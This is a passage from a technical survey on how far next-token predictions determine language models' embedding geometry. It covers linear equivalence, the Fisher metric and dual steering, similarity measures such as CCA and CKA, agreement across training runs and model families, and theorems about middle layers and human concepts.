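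Golechha and colleagues also repeated the original plots with other data. Categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same right angles and polytopes as animals. So did animal categories in a model with random, untrained unembeddings. The polytopes are unsurprising, because a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form the corners of one. Words for joy also appeared perpendicular to sadness, although the researchers expected opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.

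In an online reply, Kiho Park objected that the plot of emotions did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. A positive value fits the theory, because both vectors should contain the vector for "emotion". But it also means the method represents joy and sadness as related categories, not opposites.

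Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several to the paper. The first replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosines were far from 0, so high dimensions cannot alone explain the near-zero cosines with the actual parents. If a child and a "parent" are perpendicular and equally long, the child-minus-parent difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent.

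For the second baseline, the team shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens. The right angles between parents and child-minus-parent differences remained, which confirms that they can arise just because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. To remove this effect, the team estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines then stayed near 0 in the original model but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings.

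This result shows real structure, but it depends little on right angles. For perpendicular token vectors and a child with half of its parent's words, averaging over separate 70% samples gives a cosine of −0.24, so the shuffled result is about as expected. A component shared by words in the same category would prevent this drop in the original model, because different samples would then give nearly the same vector. Other results in the paper also suggest a shared component. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial cosine in the original model but are nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

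*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) proposes that this structure comes from which words occur together in text. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to co-occur. Under certain conditions on these co-occurrences, the directions of greatest variation in word2vec vectors first separate broad branches of the hierarchy and then finer ones. The paper reports this pattern in word2vec and a similar one in Gemma-2B's unembeddings.

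Yao and colleagues see the dispute over whitening as being about which inner product should define perpendicularity. So far, the evidence that related words share components is stronger than the evidence for the right angles.

### An inner product that depends on the text

Another approach defines the length of a change to an embedding by its effect on the predictions. Suppose we add a small vector δ to f(x). Let μ(x) be the average unembedding when we draw tokens from p(y|x). The KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones is

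log [Σ_y p(y|x) exp(δ·g(y))] − δ·μ(x) ≈ ½ δᵀH(x)δ,

where Σ_y is a sum over tokens and H(x) is now the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with each token weighted by p(y|x). The first-order terms cancel, which leaves half the variance of δ·g(y). Statisticians call H(x) the Fisher information matrix, and the lengths and angles that it defines the Fisher metric.

In an equivalent model, δ becomes Aδ and H(x) becomes A⁻ᵀH(x)A⁻¹, so δᵀH(x)δ does not change. The tokens' weights are now the model's own probabilities, so we no longer have to choose them. Chentsov's theorem also gives a mathematical reason to prefer this metric. Up to overall scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under all transformations that preserve statistical information, as Picozzi (2026) explains in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*.

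But the Fisher metric varies from text to text. In the original four-token model, H(x₁) is diagonal with entries 0.197 and 0.105, and H(x₂) has the same entries in the opposite order. A step of 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL divergence of about 0.0010 after x₁ but 0.0005 after x₂. The angle between the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 36° after x₁ and 54° after x₂. To say that two concepts are perpendicular in general, we would have to choose a text or an average over texts, which raises the problem of weights again. The covariance with equal weights is the Fisher metric in the special case of a text after which every token is equally likely.

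The metric also gives every direction nearly zero length when the model is almost certain of the next token, because small changes to the embedding then hardly affect the predictions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) must therefore assume that every direction it considers has a positive length. Picozzi adds a small second matrix to prevent zero lengths when computing steering vectors. This matrix must also change with A. When it did, the results in different coordinates agreed to within 10⁻¹², but resetting it to the identity each time changed the steering direction substantially.

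Picozzi tested the KL formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The test made changes in earlier layers, so the formula also included the derivative of the final vector with respect to the changed layer. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000. This confirms that the approximation is accurate for small steps. Larger steps need a different treatment because H changes along the way.

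### Steering with the Fisher metric

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that no single flat geometry can describe how embeddings encode meaning. One of their arguments concerns the midpoint between two texts. We can average the embeddings f(x), or average the expected unembeddings μ(x) and find the embedding that produces that average.

Suppose a model with three tokens gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 after one text, and 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10 after another. Averaging the embeddings gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35, so "the" becomes the most likely token, because only it is reasonably likely after both texts. Averaging the expected unembeddings gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, a mixture of the two predictions. The team found the same contrast in real models. In a model that matches images with captions, the midpoint between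 the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of black-and-white dogs.

Their method, dual steering, adds a multiple of a linear probe's weight vector β to μ(x) instead of f(x). A small change δ in the embedding changes μ(x) by H(x)δ, so a small step of dual steering changes the embedding by a multiple of H(x)⁻¹β. This is the same conversion as Σ⁻¹u, but with a covariance specific to the text. Park and colleagues prove that if some embedding reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions, dual steering finds it. If the concept also varies independently of everything else in the predictions, this embedding changes the other aspects of the output as little as possible. Both results take the probe as given, so they don't help if the probe has learned the wrong concept.

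In one test, the team steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs towards third-person forms after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding β to the embedding shifted much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" before the intended verbs became likely. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Picozzi also reports that corrections based on the Fisher metric cause less unintended change, in some cases up to 100 times less.

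The Fisher metric can also be used to compare models with different widths and vocabularies. Picozzi studied ten models, including transformers and other architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and used the metric to measure the distances within each model between its next-token predictions for the same set of texts. The rank correlation between two models' distances averaged 0.88, compared with 0.61 for ordinary distances between last-layer vectors and 0.62 for middle layers. Fisher distances depend only on the output probabilities, which training pushes towards the same target in every model, so their higher agreement does not show that the models' internal vectors are similar. The lower figures could partly reflect arbitrary differences in coordinates. When Picozzi stretched the coordinates at random without changing any prediction, the ordinary distances agreed less across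 models, but the agreement between Fisher distances did not change.

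## How far separately trained models agree

Separately trained models do not make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem does not determine how similar their vectors will be. Picozzi compared pairs of models that share a tokeniser by taking the square root of every next-token probability and measuring the distance between the resulting vectors. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1.41 for predictions with no overlap, and the medians ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even a tiny KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar embeddings. We therefore have to measure how closely the vectors of trained models agree, and the result depends on which measure we use.

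### Four measures of agreement

Each measure compares two models' embeddings of the same n texts after subtracting each model's average embedding. The last column gives the values for texts x₁ to x₄ in the original and transformed four-token models, which make identical predictions.

| Measure | How it works | Changes that don't affect it | Four-token models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the texts' coordinates correlate most, and averages the correlations | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
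| Best linear fit | Finds the matrix that brings one model's vectors closest to the other's | Any invertible linear map of the vectors it starts from | 0% of variance left over |
| Best rigid fit | Allows only a rotation or reflection, usually with one scale factor | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 16% of variance left over |
| Linear CKA | Makes a table of dot products between texts for each model, and takes the cosine between the two tables | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.79 |

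The first two measures test for linear equivalence. The other two ask a stricter question, which is whether the distances between texts also agree.

Unrelated models seem to agree when they are compared on too few texts. If the vectors have width d, an invertible matrix can map any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors, so the best linear fit on d or fewer texts is usually perfect. With 2,000 texts and a width of 768, a linear fit between unrelated vectors still explains about 768/2,000, or 38%, of the variance by chance. Testing the fitted matrix on new texts reveals this false agreement.

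CKA also has a chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it grows with d/n, where d is the width of the vectors and n is the number of texts. For unrelated random vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 texts, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192.

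Roeder and colleagues note that most of the variation in a network's vectors lies in a few directions, and that the many noisy directions left over can produce misleading correlations. A variant called SVCCA therefore keeps only each model's largest principal components before applying CCA. But a linear map can change which directions are largest, so a low SVCCA score doesn't rule out linear equivalence. If we keep one component in each of the four-token models, SVCCA gives 0.77 instead of 1.

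### Should a measure ignore all linear maps?

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but no other linear maps. They proved that a measure ignoring all invertible linear maps gives the same score to any two representations whose rank equals the number of examples.

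Kornblith and colleagues' deeper argument is that stretching a network's inputs changes what it learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotating the inputs does not change what the network learns, as long as the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components, a similarity that a measure would miss if it ignored stretching.

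"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image classifiers, each with ten layers and trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA and SVCCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. In a similar test on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

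This test does not settle which measure suits language models. Neighbouring layers of a network may be nearly linear transforms of each other, in which case a measure of linear equivalence should rate them as similar.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions the related objection that batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, applies an invertible linear map and changes the network's behaviour. But the behaviour changes only if the next layer stays the same. If we apply such a map to a language model's last layer, we can always adjust the unembeddings to compensate.

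The two sides are answering different questions. To find out whether two models differ in anything their predictions determine, we should ignore any difference that an invertible linear map can remove. We should ignore only rotations, reflections and scaling if we want to know whether training favours certain members of the equivalence class. Comparing the two fits shows how far the matrix A is from a rotation.

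### The first tests of the theorem

Roeder and colleagues first ran a simulation designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. They drew random points in a plane, divided them into 18 classes by angle, and trained a small network with a two-dimensional last layer to classify them. They then used this network to generate labels for two new networks of the same design, which could therefore in principle fit the labels perfectly. The mean CCA between the new networks rose to its maximum over about 4,000 training steps.

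Next, they trained networks on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Given a patch from the top half of an image, a network had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half. The networks' 64-dimensional representations became more linearly similar during training, and they were more similar for networks with more training data or more hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and collected the vectors at every token. They applied SVCCA with 16, 64, 256 and 768 components to each pair of models. On average, the last layers were more similar than any of three earlier layers.

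The GPT-2 result agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it. The four models have different widths, so if they are diverse they cannot be linearly equivalent. The layers closest to the output might also be the most alike simply because all four models predict the same kind of text. The trends on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because more data and larger networks should bring the predictions closer together, and the representations also became more linearly similar.

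### Two runs of the same language model

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* compares pairs of separately trained models, including two runs of Pythia-160M with the same architecture and data. For each pair, it fits three kinds of map between the vectors. The first can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The second is a rigid map with a scale factor, and the third is any linear map. The error is the average distance between matched vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors:

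| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For every pair, reordering does much worse than a rigid map, so the runs do not share individual coordinates. The softmax formula allows A to stretch the embeddings by any amount, yet for Pythia a rigid map, which cannot stretch any direction more than another, does almost as well as an unrestricted one. In the masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, the unrestricted map has less than half the error of the rigid one.

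The true gap for Pythia may be even smaller, because the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the maps. This favours the linear map, which at width 768 has 589,824 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation.

However, these errors are hard to interpret without knowing r, the distance of a typical vector from the average, again as a fraction of the largest distance. A fit that ignored the other model and always predicted the average would have an error of about r. The published comparison does not list r. The linear map explains about 81% of the variance and the rigid map 75% if r is 0.30, but only about 52% and 38% if r is 0.19.

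Even when A is a random matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the best rigid map with a scale factor explains about 72% of the variance, provided the embeddings vary equally in all directions. With r = 0.30, Pythia's rigid map captures 93% of what the linear map captures, which would be good evidence that the linear map is close to a rotation. With r = 0.19, it captures only 72%, no more than for a random matrix.

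*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives clearer evidence from a much smaller model. It compares five copies of a transformer with 104,000 parameters and a width of 64, trained on an artificial bracket language from different starting weights. Using one copy's internal vectors to predict another's directly gave an explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58, where zero is as good as predicting the average and unrelated vectors with equal variance would score −1. Rotating the vectors first raised the explained variance to between 0.965 and 0.987, far above the 0.72 for a random matrix.

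The same paper fitted rotations between different runs of Pythia-70M and found them statistically indistinguishable from rotations drawn at random. We would expect this if training has no preferred axes. But the best rotation between two unrelated sets of vectors would also look random, so this result does not show that the rotations fit well.

### Models of different sizes

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Models in a family share a tokeniser, so the team could compare the same 20,000 tokens across them. They computed the cosine between each pair of tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines between models. Rotating a model's vectors would not change these cosines, but most other linear maps would.

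The correlations were high for GPT-2 and Llama 3, but lower for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models are untied, and their unembeddings agreed well with those of the other models, but their input embeddings did not. This fits the theory, since the predictions constrain the unembeddings directly.

Lee and colleagues also approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. For most tokens, the weights were similar across models, so the agreement extends to small neighbourhoods.

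They then used the agreement to transfer steering vectors between models, fitting a linear map from one model's unembeddings to another's and applying it to the first model's steering vectors. In most tests on Llama 3, which covered behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, the transferred vectors had effects similar to the target model's own. In GPT-2, transferred vectors usually reduced toxic output about as well as the original ones.

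This success is indirect evidence for a near-rotation. Steering vectors change by A and unembedding differences by A⁻ᵀ, so a map fitted on unembeddings is generally wrong for steering vectors. If A doubled a vector's component along one direction, A⁻ᵀ would halve it, and the transferred vector's component would be a quarter of the correct size. The two maps agree, up to overall scale, only if A is a scaled rotation or reflection. However, the steering was done in earlier layers, where the theorem doesn't apply directly.

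The Llama models are also not fully independent. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and training them on the outputs of larger models, which could have preserved some of the original geometry. Agreement between unrelated families is weaker. The rank correlation between the last-layer distances of Picozzi's ten models averaged 0.61. It would be 1 if the models were exact rotations of one another.

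### Why penalties on both sets of vectors leave only rotations

The final normalisation layer may explain part of the pattern, since it can restrict A to a rotation when two models make the same predictions and we divide out the gains. It can't explain all of it, because a rigid map also did nearly as well as a linear one for ResNet-18, which doesn't normalise the length of its final vectors.

Another candidate is a penalty on the size of both sets of vectors, like the one that fixed the cosines in the recommender system of Steck and colleagues. Suppose that training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of

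Σ|f(x)|² + Σ|g(y)|²,

where the first sum is over the texts and the second over the tokens. All equivalent models have the same prediction error, so the penalty decides between them. It first removes the free shift, because the second sum is smallest when the average unembedding is zero.

To see what it does to A, let C_f be the sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all texts, and C_g the sum of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over all tokens, with the unembeddings centred. If we multiply the embeddings by A and the unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ, the penalty becomes

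tr(SC_f) + tr(S⁻¹C_g), with S = AᵀA,

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a diverse model, this expression grows without limit if S stretches or shrinks any direction too far. It is also strictly convex in S, so it has exactly one minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

SC_fS = C_g.

The penalty therefore determines S = AᵀA, which determines the invertible matrix A up to a rotation or reflection.

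In the original four-token model, C_f = 15I and C_g = I after centring, so the penalty is 30 + 2 = 32. Multiplying the embeddings by 0.51 and dividing the unembeddings by 0.51 lowers the penalty to its minimum of 15.5. The transformed model has a penalty of 45 + 3 = 48, which uniform scaling can lower only to 23.2. Lowering it further would require undoing the uneven stretching.

At the minimum, the new C_f and C_g are equal, so the embeddings and unembeddings vary by the same amounts in the same directions. To compute such a solution, we can take the SVD of the table of centred logits and scale both sets of singular vectors by the square roots of the singular values. This is the symmetric split that did better in Levy and Goldberg's tests of word meaning. Under these assumptions, the predictions would determine every length and angle.

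Language models meet the assumptions only partly. Weight decay doesn't penalise the embeddings directly, and a network can produce long embeddings from small weights or short ones from large weights. A final normalisation layer fixes the embeddings' lengths almost regardless of the weights below it. The penalty is also only one influence on training, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

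### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. Suppose that each embedding and unembedding can move freely. Let e(x, y) be the true probability of token y after text x minus the model's probability, multiplied by the text's share of the data. With very small steps, f(x) then moves in the direction Σ_y e(x, y)g(y), and g(y) moves in the direction Σ_x e(x, y)f(x). The resulting changes in C_f and C_g are both

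Σ e(x, y)[f(x)g(y)ᵀ + g(y)f(x)ᵀ],

summed over all texts and tokens. Their difference, C_f − C_g, therefore never changes. If all the vectors start near zero, the difference starts near zero and stays there while the vectors grow. Training then ends close to the balanced solution that the penalty would select, and separate runs that reach the same predictions differ by little more than a rotation or reflection.

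In a real language model, the embeddings can't move freely, because one network computes them all. Most language models are also trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, whose rescaling breaks both the exact equality and the rotational symmetry used in Kornblith and colleagues' argument. Even if that symmetry held, it would explain only why training favours no particular rotation, not why different runs end up so close to rotations of one another.

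Theories of next-token training predict a further link between embeddings and unembeddings. Balestriero and LeCun describe neural collapse, in which the embeddings of texts followed by the same token gather around that token's unembedding. Language models approach this pattern as they grow. If, in both models, every centred unembedding had an embedding that was the same fixed multiple of it, A and A⁻ᵀ would be equal up to scale, so A could only be a rotation or reflection with a scale factor. But most texts have several plausible next tokens, so the collapse can only be partial.

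All three mechanisms imply that embeddings and unembeddings share their main directions, which we can check within a single model. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the embedding and unembedding difference vectors for a concept were almost parallel, but in LLaMA-2 they were much less aligned. The mechanisms may well push real models towards a common geometry, but they determine it less tightly than the derivations suggest.

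### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if they are trained on different tasks or some learn from images and others from text. It suggests that the representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

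The identifiability theorem does not predict that image models and language models will agree. It applies to models that assign probabilities to the same tokens after the same texts. An image model has different inputs and usually different outputs, so it cannot make the same predictions as a language model. Agreement between the two would need another cause, such as photographs and captions describing the same things.

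The main evidence comes from captioned images. Researchers run each image through an image model and its caption through a language model, find each pair's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many the two models share. With 1,024 pairs, about 1% of the neighbours would match by chance. The overlap increases with the language model's ability, as do other measures of similarity, including centered kernel alignment (CKA).

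Gröger and colleagues suspected that model size was inflating the scores. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score, because studies usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layers. They counted a score only if it exceeded what shuffled data would normally produce.

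They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the agreement score and the language model's ability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Distance after the best rigid fit | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

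In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models had in common. After correction, agreement on these links also increased with the models' ability.

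This extends the result, but less than the word "global" suggests. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so part of the new measure is local too.

When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement fell and the trend with ability flattened. However, the stricter settings require very close matches. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 at the most tolerant setting, but to less than 0.0001 at the middle one, where even a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37. Distances between images are unlikely to match distances between captions that closely.

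### When convergence between images and text has a proof

Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of the Platonic hypothesis for models that learn to give similar embeddings to paired examples. In their idealised setting, a finite set of world states produces both images and texts, and each image or text could have come from only one state. Suppose the pairs in both kinds of data connect the same states, and each training problem has a unique solution up to rotation. Then a model trained only on images and a model trained only on texts learn embeddings that differ only by a rotation or reflection.

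Next-token prediction effectively pairs the start of a document with its continuation. The two share an author, a style and a choice of words, as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expected language models to use some of their dimensions to represent features of wording that no image could reveal. Their theorem does not cover next-token training, so this prediction needs to be tested.

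One experiment compared text models of the same size, trained on the same captions, with a separately trained image model. The text model that learned from pairs of captions of the same image shared 6.2% of its nearest neighbours with the image model, compared with 4.2% for the model trained on next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model pairs of captions raised its overlap only to 4.3%, so the difference comes mainly from the training objective rather than the extra information.

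In a larger experiment, a text model with 109 million parameters shared 18.4% of its neighbours with DINOv2, a widely used image model. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the language models tested, shared 15.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because an image-captioning system wrote many of its training texts. Training with next-token prediction on the same texts gave 11.1%.

These percentages show only partial convergence. An overlap of 15.4% is about 15 times the chance level, but it means that a large language model and an image model share only one or two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

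Text statistics do not seem to fully explain the agreement. Picozzi compared distances between last-layer vectors in two language models with distances in an image model trained without language. The rank correlation was 0.39, and 84% of the association remained after controlling for how often words occur together.

Convergence with image models is also evidence about which member of an equivalence class training produces. Equivalent models can have different nearest neighbours, so some can overlap with an image model more than others do. If language models consistently develop neighbourhoods that resemble those of image models, something besides the final predictions must favour those neighbourhoods. However, most of these studies search all layers for the best match, so they provide less evidence about the last layer than about the network as a whole.

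## Earlier layers, input embeddings and human concepts

The theorems so far cover f(x) and g(y), the two vectors in the last dot product. Much interpretability research instead examines earlier layers, or treats a model's vectors as a record of human concepts such as topic or sentiment. Equal predictions alone do not justify conclusions about earlier layers or human concepts. Recent theorems show that such conclusions follow under extra assumptions, but language models satisfy some of these assumptions poorly.

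### Why the proof stops at the last layer

The proof for the last layer writes the log-ratios as linear equations and solves them for f(x). For an earlier layer, let m(x) be the layer's output and t the computation that the remaining layers perform, so that f(x) = t(m(x)). Each log-ratio is then t(m(x))·g₀(y). Because t is nonlinear, the equations are not linear in m(x), so inverting a matrix no longer solves them.

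Many different middle layers are compatible with the same predictions. Take any invertible function T, replace m(x) by T(m(x)), and let the later layers apply T⁻¹ before they do anything else. Suppose, for example, that a middle layer of the four-token model already contains the final embeddings, and that T(a, b) = (a, b + a²):

| Text | Original middle layer | New middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
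| x₂ | (2, −1) | (2, 3) |
| x₃ | (3, 1) | (3, 10) |
| x₄ | (−1, 3) | (−1, 4) |

The later layers of the new model subtract a² from the second coordinate, which restores every embedding and prediction. In the original middle layer, the vector for x₃ is the sum of the vectors for x₁ and x₂. In the new middle layer, the vectors for x₁ and x₂ sum to (3, 6), but the vector for x₃ is (3, 10), so no linear map relates the two layers. A middle layer can also carry information that later layers discard, so even an invertible nonlinear map between two models' middle layers may not exist.

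A given transformer can't implement every T exactly. But its feedforward networks can approximate a smooth function such as a² over a limited range, so the architecture still allows many choices of T.

### The input embedding table

Every layer of the network lies between the input embeddings and the logits. In a simple network that starts by multiplying each input embedding by a weight matrix, we can double the first coordinate of every input embedding and halve the first column of the matrix without changing the product. But if "cat" was at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), the distance between them rises from 1.41 to 2.24.

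Transformer blocks add their results to the vectors they receive, so part of the input embedding reaches later layers unchanged. If the embedding table changes, more of the later weights therefore have to change to compensate. An extra feedforward layer at the bottom could do all the compensating instead. It would only need to map each token's new vector back to its old one. Because the vocabulary is finite, this is possible for practically any table that gives every token a different vector.

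We can therefore infer very little from the predictions about distances and directions in a separate input table, which fits the poor agreement that Lee and colleagues found for the input embeddings of untied Llama 3 models. With weight tying, however, the input embeddings are also the unembeddings, so by the last-layer theorem the predictions determine them up to a linear map and a shift.

### A theorem for middle layers

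To constrain m(x), we have to restrict the layers above it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves a result for the case in which those layers hardly change distances. Suppose two models have the same outputs, so t(m(x)) = t′(m′(x)) for every input. Suppose also that t and t′ multiply the distance between any two nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Then some rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift, or a combination of these) brings the vectors of one middle layer to within

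c√(2L + L²) Δ

of the other's. Here Δ is the largest distance between two vectors in the layer, and c depends only on the layer's width. If L = 0, the two layers match exactly after a rigid map.

The proof has four steps:

1. Undoing t′ after applying t gives a map T from the first model's middle layer to the second's.
2. Since t and t′ each change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, T changes them by at most (1 + L)².
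3. The proof assumes that the vectors fill a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding up small steps along such lines extends the bound to large distances, so T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
4. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä showed in 2001 that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and such a map must be rigid.

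The paper tests the idea on pairs of small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) trained on handwritten digits. The decoder's design limits its distortion to 1/α³, where α is an adjustable setting, so the limit is 1 for α = 1 and 8 for α = 0.5. As the theorem predicts, pairs with less distortion matched more closely after a rigid map.

The bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so a distortion of 1% (L = 0.01) gives a bound of 2.7Δ, which is larger than the whole set of vectors. A bound of 0.1Δ would require L below about 0.000014. The paper's formula for c grows exponentially with the width and exceeds 10¹⁸³ at 768 dimensions. A better proof might yield a much smaller constant, but for now the autoencoder experiment is stronger evidence for approximate agreement than the bound.

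### Do transformers meet the conditions?

The paper's stated main limitation is that the distance condition is hard to test. In support of the condition, the paper argues that many common training techniques push networks towards "dynamical isometry", in which a small change at one layer causes a change of similar size at a later layer.

The final normalisation layer is an obvious problem. RMSNorm sends (1, 2) and (2, 4) to practically the same vector, which almost erases the distance between them, so L must be very large unless the vectors before it already have similar lengths. Attention is another problem, because f(x) depends on the middle-layer vectors at all positions, and m(x) would have to include them all. Also, because texts are sequences of discrete tokens, their vectors are separate points, which can approximate a convex set but can't fill one.

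The paper's extension to GPT-style models also has a gap. The theorem requires equal outputs, but the last-layer theorem gives embeddings that are equal only up to a linear map. For example, if a model's middle layer is its last layer, then t does nothing and L = 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving that of every unembedding gives another such model with the same predictions. The two models' middle layers then differ by a stretch that no rigid map can remove.

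We can repair the argument by treating the centred logits as the outputs, since equal predictions determine them exactly. But t then includes multiplication by the unembeddings, so that multiplication must also preserve distances. In GPT-2 it does not, because the unembeddings' singular values range from large to almost zero. A final normalisation layer that restricts A to a rotation would also repair the argument, but it brings back the problem of erased lengths.

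These objections concern the proof. Middle layers of separately trained models may still resemble each other, but whether they do in language models has to be measured, because equal predictions do not guarantee it.

### From a linear map to single coordinates

Even at the last layer, the predictions leave single coordinates undetermined. Independent component analysis (ICA), the method whose theory inspired the last-layer theorem, can sometimes remove this ambiguity. We apply it to each model separately:

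1. Whiten the vectors, which reduces any linear map between the two models to a rotation or reflection.
2. Choose the rotation that makes the distribution of each coordinate as different as possible from a Gaussian. Mixtures of independent signals tend to look more Gaussian than the signals themselves.

Suppose two coordinates are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the vectors are the corners of a square. The average fourth power of each coordinate is 1. If we rotate the square by 45°, its corners lie at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41), and the average rises to 2. For a Gaussian with the same variance, it is 3. ICA therefore selects the original axes, where the average is furthest from the Gaussian value, but it can't determine their order or signs because these don't affect the score. If the coordinates were Gaussian, every rotation would score 3, so ICA couldn't distinguish between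 them.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves that if two models' vectors are nearly linear transforms of each other, ICA gives nearly the same coordinates in both, apart from order and sign, even if the coordinates aren't truly independent. But the proof assumes that ICA has one clearly best solution and that small changes to the vectors don't lead to a different one, which is close to assuming the result.

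In practice, ICA removed only part of the ambiguity, and most of the disagreement between individual coordinates in Pythia-160M remained. The best rigid map, fitted to matched vectors from both models, reduced the error between the two Pythia runs below the level reached by reordering and sign flips alone. ICA achieved only 25% of that reduction. It achieved 40% for a pair of image classifiers, and 38% and 59% for two pairs of masked autoencoders.

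### Consistent representations and true factors

Even if ICA gave every run the same coordinates, those coordinates might not correspond to anything outside the model. The paper uses "statistical identifiability" to mean agreement between training runs, and "structural identifiability" to mean recovery of the factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability is the stronger property, because two runs that both recover the true factors must agree.

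Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the difference. If the data are y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, everyone who fits a line by minimising the squared error gets the same one, y = 3x − 1, even though no straight line generated the data.

For structural identifiability, the paper has to make assumptions about the world as well as the model. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. The paper then tests autoencoders on image collections with known factors, such as an object's shape and colour. ICA raised a score, which measures how well each coordinate isolates a single factor, from 0.34 to 0.79 on one collection of computer-generated images, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on real images of a robot.

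Text has no such answer key, so a theorem about human concepts in language models has to assume something about how concepts produce text.

### A theorem about human concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that a model's embedding is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. Unlike the explanation by Jiang and colleagues, theirs does not rely on gradient descent.

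They assume that a hidden combination c of discrete concepts, such as a topic and a sentiment, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, would give 1,024 possible combinations. They also assume that, given c, the next token doesn't depend on the text. This is a strong assumption, because c must then include every detail that matters for the next token, even the name of a character who is about to reappear, which would make it much more detailed than a list of familiar human concepts.

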